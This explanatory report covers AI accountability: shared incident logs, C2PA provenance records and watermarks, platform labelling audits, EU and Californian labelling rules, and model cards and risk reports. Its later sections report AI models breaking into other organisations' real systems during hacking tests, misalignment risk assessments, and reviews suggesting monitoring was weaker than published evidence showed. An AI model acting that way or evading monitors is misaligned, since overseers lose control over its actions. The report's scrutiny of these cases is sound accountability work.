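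Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that everyone involved should keep logs that let the others reconstruct what happened. He recommends that companies testing agents record the model's actions, tool calls and network activity on a single clock, and have a tested way to reach an outside organisation. A company that already traces its agents could do most of this with little extra work, and having someone read a contact email address at weekends would take even less.

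It is harder to tell whether a shared extract is complete. A company that removes secrets from a trace could also remove an embarrassing warning, and the victim would see at most that something was missing. Someone independent would have to compare the extract with the original. METR did something close to this in August, but it was invited to, charged no fee, and examined an incident that was already famous.

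## Content provenance standards and watermarks

Unlike agent traces, which normally stay with the company that recorded them, pictures, videos and sound recordings spread across websites, and people who find them may want to know whether an AI model made them. Content provenance is information attached to such a file about its origin and edits. The main commercial system for it grew out of artists' and news organisations' need to prove that their work was theirs.

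### Who wanted provenance

In November 2019, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times and Twitter. Many of Adobe's customers post their work online and soon find copies without their name. A record of authorship inside the file could help them get credit, and perhaps more work.

News organisations had a related problem, because anyone could put a broadcaster's logo on an invented story. The BBC and Microsoft worked on this in Project Origin, which aimed to let viewers confirm that a report came from the organisation named on it. In 2021 the two efforts led to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a free technical standard for provenance records called Content Credentials.

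Camera makers could sell the feature to photographers who have to convince picture desks that their photographs are genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to support the standard. Google later brought the standard to phones with the Pixel 10, which adds a record to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. 9to5Google reports that Google is extending this to video on the Pixel 8 and later models.

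AI companies, by contrast, adopted the standard because they needed a way to mark pictures as artificial. Seven of them had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop such marks. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024 and joined C2PA's steering committee, where Google, Meta and Microsoft also have seats. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining too, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

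Buyers of AI-made pictures create less commercial demand for provenance labels than photographers do. They rarely ask for a label, and advertisers may prefer not to have one. But IT Brief New Zealand reports that cloud companies increasingly sell media authentication as part of their risk-management products, to customers who handle large amounts of digital content.

### How a signed record works

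Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. Using the terms in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the process goes like this:

1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, about the picture. They might give the camera model and the time, and the photographer can choose to add a name or a place.

2. The camera computes a hash of the picture, the same kind of short fingerprint that AI chips use in attestation, and adds it as another assertion. This ties the record to one particular picture.

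3. The camera lists all the assertions in a "claim", with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is. A separate service may add a signed time stamp.

4. The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature into a "manifest" and stores it in the picture file.

5. A reader's software later recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

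If someone paints a car out of the picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the record. If they change the time in the record, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. They could rewrite the claim as well, but they don't have the camera's key, so they would have to sign it with their own. The reader's software would then show a different signer or warn that it does not recognise the signer.

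Honest editing also changes the hash. When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph in Photoshop, the program creates a second manifest that describes the crop, contains a hash of the new version and refers to the camera's manifest, which stays in the file. Readers can then follow the history from the camera to the published picture. If the editor uses a program that does not support the standard, the record may disappear or fail the check. A failed check shows that something changed, but not whether a forger altered the file or a website compressed it.

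Anyone can create a key and sign with it, so readers need to know which signers to trust. C2PA (2025) describes one list for signers and another for the services that issue time stamps, both covered by a programme that tests whether products follow the standard. According to imgkey, an unofficial guide, the specification leaves the definition of a trustworthy signer to the separately managed list. An overseer who relies on that list depends on an industry body steered partly by companies that sell image generators. But anyone can check a signature, so a government that distrusted C2PA's list could keep its own.

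*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that a valid provenance record does not show that the content is true, and that a signer can add a record to an old file and state whatever they want in it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a record also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If someone points a signing camera at a good print of an AI-made picture, the camera will correctly sign a photograph of that print.

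### Marks inside the picture

Signed records are also easy to lose. The file stores them separately from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture them, and many websites remove them when compressing uploads. A watermark avoids this by changing the content itself.

Google's watermark, SynthID, works in images, video, sound and text. For images, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another detects the changes. Google trains the detector on altered copies so that it can still find the watermark after someone crops or compresses the image.

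A text watermark affects the model's choice of words. In a simplified version, a secret key marks half of the possible next words as favoured at each point, and the model chooses those more often. An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words. If a watermarked text contained 120, that would be good evidence of the watermark, because only about one ordinary text in 350 would have as many by chance. In a text of 20 words, the same preference would produce 12 favoured words instead of the 10 expected by chance. About a quarter of ordinary texts of that length would have at least 12, so the count would be almost no evidence of a watermark.

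Watermarks usually contain much less information than a signed record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images under a partnership with Google, and in July it extended this to audio.

| What happens to an AI-made picture | Signed record | Watermark |
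|---|---|---|
| Someone crops it in a program that supports the standard | Stays, with a new entry | Usually stays |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually stays |
| A website compresses it and drops the extra data | Lost | Usually stays |
| Someone attacks the watermark with removal software | Lost or no longer valid | May be lost |
| The generator never added any marks | Absent | Absent |

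A watermark can also contain an identifier that points to a copy of the signed record in a database, so software can recover the history after a website has removed it.

Sometimes a picture carries both a camera's signature and an AI watermark, which contradict each other. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats this as useful because it gives a reviewer a good reason to investigate. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) mentions researchers who see such contradictions as a problem. Both views are reasonable, since the contradiction would help a fact-checker who has time to investigate but confuse someone scrolling past the picture.

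Watermarks can catch people who hoped to avoid a label. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) reports that a photography competition disqualified its winner after someone found a SynthID mark in the picture. The entrant either did not know about the mark or had not managed to remove it. Future entrants may try harder to remove it, and the European Broadcasting Union notes that internet users have already built tools that they claim can remove SynthID.

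Checking for a watermark normally requires a detector from the company that added it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* offers the public a detector that also recognises content from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA, with Apple to follow. This is convenient, but users have to trust Google's result. When OpenAI's own tool finds no mark, it does not rule out OpenAI as the source of the picture, because someone may have removed the mark.

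### What happens after uploading

Most people see pictures on social media, so a provenance mark helps them only if the platform detects it and displays a label. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, none of them kept the credentials or let users see them.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same year on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test on the same platforms in March 2026, using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

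| Test | What the testers uploaded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 | 1 video, on eight platforms | Only YouTube gave any sign, in a description that users had to open |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 169 labelled (33%); Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |

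Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two audits. The samples are modest and their make-up changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both audits probably also overstate how well labelling works in general. In March, Indicator used tools from three large companies that had promised to mark their output, and posted the results on platforms that had promised to look for such marks. Platforms would probably label pictures from an obscure generator less often.

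Some of the failures began with the generators. Indicator found that Google had become more consistent about attaching C2PA records, but Meta did not seem to attach them to images and videos from its meta.ai service, despite its seat on the steering committee. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for news, reports that Meta AI instead marked its images as artificial in a different field, which IPTC defines. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they did not read that field.

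Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore does not prove that the file arrived without a record. The Verge similarly complained that every clip from OpenAI's video generator, Sora, contained a C2PA record, but hardly any viewer would have known.

Indicator's method is attractive to an overseer because it needs nobody's permission. A regulator can make some pictures, post them and count how many get labeled. The company doesn't have to hand over logs or admit inspectors, and it can't easily treat the regulator's pictures better than everyone else's if the accounts posting them look ordinary.

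### The European and Californian rules

For years, companies added marks voluntarily. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator its March results confirmed that "voluntary commitments by the tech companies in the study cannot be taken seriously". By the summer, California and the European Union required labelling.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output so that software can detect it. Organisations that use the generators, which the Act calls deployers, must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person takes editorial responsibility for it. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text. Makers of generators with more than a million monthly users must add hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free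 detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

| From | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark their output; deployers must label deepfakes and some text | Large generators must mark their output and offer a detector |
| 2 December 2026 | Generators already on the market before August must mark their output too | |
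| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must look for provenance data and may not strip it; websites may not knowingly offer generators for download that add no marks |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the EU's code must make their detectors work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras and phones must give users the option of a hidden mark |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging duties for high-risk systems by more than a year, but it gave older generators only the four extra months shown in the table to meet the marking duty. Legislators found it easier to insist on marking, perhaps because companies already had the tools.

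The European Union's code of practice on marking and labelling shows how closely the law follows those tools. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, but Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as a way to show compliance.

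Providers who sign the code promise to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026) observes that the code doesn't name C2PA, but that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. A standard that photographers and publishers wanted for their own work has become the practical way for AI companies to meet a European obligation. The code also requires signatories to offer a free way to detect their marks, to preserve existing marks where feasible when their systems transform a picture, and to forbid users from deliberately removing marks.

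Eighty-two organisations had signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice by August, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Google was one of them. Its head of European policy warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get the context they need. Google has an interest in lighter rules, but the worry is fair, because people may stop noticing labels if they appear on every picture with a retouched sky.

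Early compliance was poor. Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked for the detectors that the new laws require and found them for six of thirteen companies. Indicator reports that they fooled all but one of these detectors.

The European rules also leave out much of the route from generator to viewer. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal purposes is not a deployer and so has no duty to label it. Reed Smith adds that a platform does not become a deployer by showing what others have made. The European Commission's guidelines only encourage platforms to label such content, although Indicator's audits found many of the failures on platforms. California's rules will apply to large platforms from January, but HaystackID's *California’s AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe’s Article 50* points out that the Californian law does not prohibit distributing software that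 removes the marks.

Both laws allow for some technical limits. The guidelines exempt short outputs, translations and computer code from the marking duty. A short text has few words that can carry a watermark, and changing words in code to fit a watermark might break the code.

### What a missing label means

C2PA's first users wanted people to know who they were, since artists and news agencies benefit from signing their work. Overseers worry more about people who pass off invented events as real, and those people have a reason to leave their content unlabeled.

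Suppose a website holds 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-made, and 30% of those have a label. Then 90 pictures carry a label, which for practical purposes is enough to identify them as AI-made. The other 910 consist of 700 real pictures and 210 AI-made ones, so an unlabelled picture has a 23% chance of being AI-made, only slightly less than the 30% chance a viewer would have given it before looking for a label.

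Better labelling would help. If companies labelled 90% of the AI-made pictures, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled pictures, about 4%, would be AI-made. But people who make pictures to deceive are more likely to remove the labels. If 30 of the 300 AI-made pictures were deliberate deceptions and their makers removed every mark, those could be the 30 left unlabelled. Viewers who had learned that unlabelled pictures are nearly always real would be the most likely to believe these deceptions.

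The other way to make a missing label informative is to sign real photographs. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that checkers can deter people from removing records only if they treat a missing record as suspicious, and that this requires applying provenance tools to all content, synthetic or not. In the original example, suppose cameras had signed 90% of the 700 real pictures. That would leave 70 real and 210 AI-made pictures with no record of either kind, so an unmarked picture would have a 75% chance of being AI-made. But the 70 real pictures would also come under suspicion, even though their photographers might have used an old camera or had a good reason not to sign.

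### Campaign videos

Political advertisers in the 2026 American midterm campaign could have disclosed their use of AI, but mostly did not. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified 164 political advertisements made at least partly with AI by early September. By mid-October, the count had reached 220, with at least $137 million spent on them, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of these videos contained no disclosure.

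The researchers could count only the advertisements they recognised as AI-made. Convincing videos without a disclaimer are the easiest to miss, so the true share without disclosure may be higher. But the total also includes videos made only partly with AI, and not every such use would mislead a voter.

American election law generally requires these advertisers to name themselves in their advertisements, so officials could have contacted them. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports for the Associated Press that disclosure was still lacking despite state laws. The finding concerns notices that viewers can see, so it does not show how many of the files contained a C2PA record or watermark. It does suggest that having the technology matters little if the person publishing the video prefers not to disclose and expects no penalty.

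Labeling a video as AI-generated may do little to inform viewers. Rzeczpospolita's *Unia każe oznaczać treści AI* (2026) describes a Republican advertisement in which the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico appeared to read out old tweets and comment on them with pleasure. Talarico never made those comments. The advertisement displayed the words "AI GENERATED" in small type in the bottom right corner.

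### Models that people run themselves

A person who wants unmarked images can download an image model and run it at home, where they control the software. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, added a watermark in a separate step after making the picture, and users could turn it off by deleting a line of code. A watermark trained into the model itself is harder to remove, but a determined user can retrain the model to remove it.

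California's rule for websites that host models is meant to address this gap. From January, these websites must not knowingly offer a generator that does not add the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). This may reduce the number of such generators on well-known websites, where many people look first. The rule does not affect copies already on people's computers, and because it applies only to websites that act knowingly, one that does not check its generators may avoid it.

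The European guidelines instead apply Article 50 to complete open-source systems but not to open-source components, such as a model that no one has yet built into a system. A hobbyist who builds such a model into a system for private use would probably not have a deployer's duties either. Audits of large companies are still worthwhile because most people use whatever tool is convenient, but these audits can't measure how much unmarked content comes from elsewhere.

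### Risks for honest photographers

*Rzeczpospolita* raises the worry that a standard for proving authenticity could become a way to track people. Someone who films police beating a protester may want viewers to trust the video without the police finding out who took it. But a signed record can include the time, place and device, and even without a name, the same signature on two pictures may show that they came from the same camera.

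The standard does not require a photographer's name, and the legal rules offer some privacy protection. In Europe, the code encourages signatories to keep private information separate from the mark that identifies AI content. California will require new cameras to offer a mark only as an option. These measures help as long as signing is voluntary. If newspapers and courts come to distrust unsigned pictures, someone who films the police will have to sign the footage to be believed, even if signing puts them in danger.

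Privacy is also one reason platforms remove metadata, since a photo's metadata can reveal where someone lives. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), which proposes a system for authenticating photographs while protecting privacy, refers to research on Facebook's removal of metadata for this purpose. Removing metadata to protect privacy can also delete the evidence that a picture is AI-made. A platform can remove the private details and keep that evidence, but it has to decide what to keep, and deleting everything is simpler.

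Signing can fail as well. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned image with a new exposure, and the camera then signed the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, which also removed the proof from genuine photographs already signed with them. Attestation in AI chips has the same weakness, since a flaw elsewhere in the device can make a secret key in hardware unreliable.

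*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the design of the C2PA standard. C2PA guarantees only that software can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file. The rest of the file, called the exclusion range, can change without breaking the check, and it could include an ordinary date or caption field. The paper argues that a provenance system should detect any change to the file. It also says promotional material has sometimes overstated what the technology can do, which may lead the public and policymakers to trust a signature too much.

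Labelling mistakes can hurt photographers even when the signatures are valid. The Verge reported that Meta had labelled some photographers' edited pictures as AI-made. Many editing programs now use AI for small jobs such as removing dust, so a record that correctly mentions AI can lead a platform to wrongly label the whole picture as AI-made.

The standard's defenders have a good answer to part of this criticism. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent", and recommends using it alongside watermarks, logs and contracts. On that view, C2PA has not failed just because a liar leaves a file unsigned. Parsons also expected more platforms to start displaying the records, and Indicator's second audit found some improvement. Nikon could at least revoke its certificates, an option that an ordinary date field doesn't offer.

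Some users have meanwhile stopped expecting the standard to expose fakes. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a journalist's report from a Tokyo conference on media provenance, describes a shift towards using the standard to prove that real footage is real, with Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example. This use depends much less on other people's cooperation. If a broadcaster signs everything it publishes, a missing signature becomes informative about footage attributed to it, even if most of the internet remains unsigned. A viewer who sees a clip with the broadcaster's logo on social media, where the provenance record may have disappeared, can look for the signed original on the broadcaster's website. If it isn't there, the viewer has good reason to doubt the clip.

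## Model cards and evaluation reports

Developers describe an AI model's uses, limits and test results in a model card, a short document that accompanies the model. Researchers first proposed these cards to protect people whom a model might harm. Companies now use them to sell models and, increasingly, to comply with the law.

### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Researchers kept finding, only after commercial AI systems were in use, that the systems made more mistakes about some groups than others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face-recognition systems could not detect her face, and later showed that such systems made far more errors with darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have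 foreseen this, because the documentation, if there was any, contained little about how well a model performed.

Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that makers of electronic components already publish datasheets giving each part's performance under different conditions. They wanted something similar for AI models, one or two pages long, under nine headings. One of their two sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs:

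| Heading | What belongs there | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made it, when, which version | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Age and gender, with skin type, camera and lighting as further possibilities |
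| Metrics | How to count errors | Four error rates, with margins of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | What the testers used, and why | Photos of celebrities from a public collection |
| Training data | The same for training, as far as possible | Other photos from that collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and sensitive data | The faces belong to public figures |
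| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested | No results by race or skin type |

The breakdown by group is the most important part. Suppose the program labels 1,000 photos as smiling and 60 of those labels (6%) are wrong. If 100 of the photos show older men and 24 of the errors are among them, the error rate is 24% for older men and 4% for everyone else. A buyer who saw only the 6% would miss this difference. These figures are invented, but the real card also showed that false reports of smiles were much more common for older men than for other groups.

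The second sample card covered a program that scores comments for toxicity. The program's first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" expresses the hope that developers will publish cards partly because cards help customers compare models. It also says that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and that a standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. It recommends using cards alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

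### Product pages and system cards

Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, did much to make model cards common. A model's card is the first page visitors see when they look up the model on the site. Tags at the top of the card give the licence, the languages and the kind of task, and the site's search uses them. Developers who want people to find their models therefore have a reason to fill in the tags, but search gives them no similar reason to describe the models' weaknesses.

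Large companies want to know more than a public model card contains. A bank choosing an AI supplier typically sends a questionnaire asking where its data will go and whether the supplier will train on it. The answers may be more precise than anything in the card, because they can become part of a contract, but overseers rarely see them.

The companies with the most capable models developed a much longer document, the system card, which covers both the model and the safeguards around it, such as filters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and described tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The outside group that ran those tests later became METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

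### A short card and a long report

The short product card is still in use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a cheap, fast model for jobs such as translation. The first rows of its results table compare the model's prices, starting at $0.30 per million input tokens, with those of rival models. The next rows give benchmark scores for coding, computer use and handling long documents, so a customer could choose a model from this table alone.

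Google is fairly candid in these figures. They show OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini beating Google's model on several tests, for example by 59.2% to 54.0% on working from a command line. Customers and competitors can run many of the same tests, so Google would risk embarrassment if it inflated its scores.

The safety figures are harder to use because Google gives only the change since the previous model, such as a fall of 8.14 percentage points in answers that break its safety policies on text. That could be an impressive fall from 10% to about 2%, or a fall from 50% to about 42%, which would leave a model that few people should use. Readers can't get the starting rate from earlier cards, because Google has since changed its tests and warns that the results are not comparable. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests either, since Google ran them internally.

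The card refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card for nine topics, including training data, hardware and acceptable uses, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for two others. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), about the model that outsiders later tested in an enclave, was more self-contained and summarised the kinds of training data, the filtering and the safeguards. Cross-references avoid repetition across similar products, but anyone checking the newer model has to read at least three cards.

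Google did not run its full set of tests for severe risks on the new model, Flash-Lite. It had already tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not reach any of the danger levels in Google's safety framework, and it judged that Flash-Lite was not meaningfully more capable in the relevant areas. This is a sensible way to save effort on a smaller model. But the argument depends on that judgement, and the card gives no figures to support it, so readers have to take Google's word for it.

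Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is at the other extreme. Anthropic publishes such reports in addition to its system cards, to assess the risks from all its models together. One large section of this report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite card | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model on sale | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one |
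| Argument about severe risks | One paragraph, based on another model's results | More than 60 pages on misalignment alone, built on eight main claims |
| Monitoring inside the company | Not covered | A detailed appendix |
| Limitations | Includes hallucinations, occasional slowness and timeouts | Includes the chance that models have hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |

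A business that wants to translate invoices needs the first document but has little use for the second. Some information matters to both audiences. A school buying a chatbot and a regulator worried about children would both like to know how often the model produces harmful answers, but the changes in Google's table don't show that.

### How much developers disclose

Studies from before 2025 found that developers filled in some headings far more often than others. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reported a substantial gap between the original proposal and the cards people wrote. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. About three-quarters had a section on training, but fewer than one in five had one on limitations or on evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor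 ones or none, and downloads of those models rose modestly, so better documentation may attract users.

Many of those cards came from hobbyists and students, so they are a poor guide to what large companies do. The nine headings also fit today's models less well. A smile detector performs one task, so its developer can list the groups and conditions that might affect it. People use a general-purpose model for everything from homework to medical questions, and no developer could test every combination. *EvalCards* (2025) similarly argues that the guidance for model cards predates such models and assumes traditional kinds of evaluation.

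More recently, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search for the information and checked by hand everything the agents found.

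The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average score has fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added low-scoring companies such as xAI. But most companies that appeared in both years also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some had stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed the computation and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

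The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the idea that business customers demand documentation, but Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only in the middle. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which belong with Amazon to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

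Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models and with what effects. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers during training. For many of these topics, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

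The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true or the model is safe. It also rewards effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher.

### What the law adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form. The code is voluntary, but following it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Much of the information the form asks for commonly appears in model cards, including the model's name, release date, inputs and outputs, licence and intended uses.

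California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

| Subject | EU documentation form | SB 53, for large developers |
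|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types, sources, and how the company obtained and filtered them | Not required |
| Computation and energy used in training | Required | Not required |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | Not in the form; a separate safety report covers the most powerful models | A public summary, including how far outsiders were involved |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Not in the form | Regular summaries for a state office |
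| Serious incidents | Not in the form; a separate duty covers the most powerful models | A report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The form therefore covers the topics on which Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive. Companies give some of the information to businesses that build products on their models and must show the rest to the authorities on request. The form does not make the answers public, so a company could comply fully and still get a low score in the index. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to answer, but it prevents outside researchers from noticing an implausible figure.

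SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in model cards, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and questions about internal records. But someone would first have to discover that the statement was false. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, though it does not require companies to hire an outsider to check the card. A company that involved no outside testers can comply by saying so.

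### What a card at release leaves out

A company normally publishes a model card when it starts selling a model. It has no commercial reason to publish one for a model it never sells, even if its own staff use that model for important work. In July 2026 Anthropic had such a model, known only as Model 2, which it had no plans to release and considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The public learned of Model 2 from the risk report, because it covers the company as a whole.

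The risk report also disclosed a failure in the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A model card can accurately describe a filter in the product while the same model runs without it elsewhere. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure. The Next Web considered the failure the most serious thing in the report, but most press coverage overlooked it.

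Some facts about a model become known only long after its release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. A set-up error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three of the incidents on 30 July.

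In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that that search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident in them. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had been on sale for months when Anthropic found the incident, so no card written for its release could have mentioned it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

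METR's request helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to check its own files to share them. A company that only writes a model card for customers never has to do this check.

METR has tried assessing AI risks independently of release dates. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR calls regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing single models as they go on sale.

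### Who chooses and reports the tests

Even a complete and up-to-date card would be limited, because the company decides which tests to run, which results to publish and how to describe them.

Readers also cannot confirm where the numbers came from. The four providers that Ansari studied do not sign their evaluation results cryptographically. A signature could tie a result to a particular tester and model version, so nobody could later change the score or attach it to a different model. Signatures would be cheap to add, but customers have not asked for them. A signature would not show that the test was good or that the company had published all its results.

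An outside reader can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different levels of access. In May, using unpublished material, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR later issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report.

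The second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The company had rated this risk "very low" in February. The three METR researchers read the internal version of the August report, which contained material missing from the public one, but saw none of the underlying records.

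Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Reassurance based on limited capabilities is much weaker than the word "low" suggests, since it will weaken as models become more capable.

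The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. But the omission made the company look better, and only a reader with both versions could have noticed.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, so they could find gaps in its argument but could not check its figures. Anthropic could also veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing from the company. The reviewers expect better terms in future.

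The third review had some of those terms. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the internal report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

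The extra access exposed a disagreement over a threshold that Anthropic had written, but did not overturn the company's main conclusion. When a company both sets a threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, unclear cases will tend to be decided in its favor, even if everyone involved is honest.

### The end of OpenAI's Evals platform

Developers who build products on a model need their own tests, because a general benchmark doesn't measure whether a travel agency's chatbot quotes the right fares. OpenAI's Evals platform let them write test questions, set the criteria for a good answer and compare results on a dashboard. OpenAI recommended such tests especially for customers switching to a new model. An auditor could have asked a customer for these results, which may reveal more about a particular use than the underlying model's card does.

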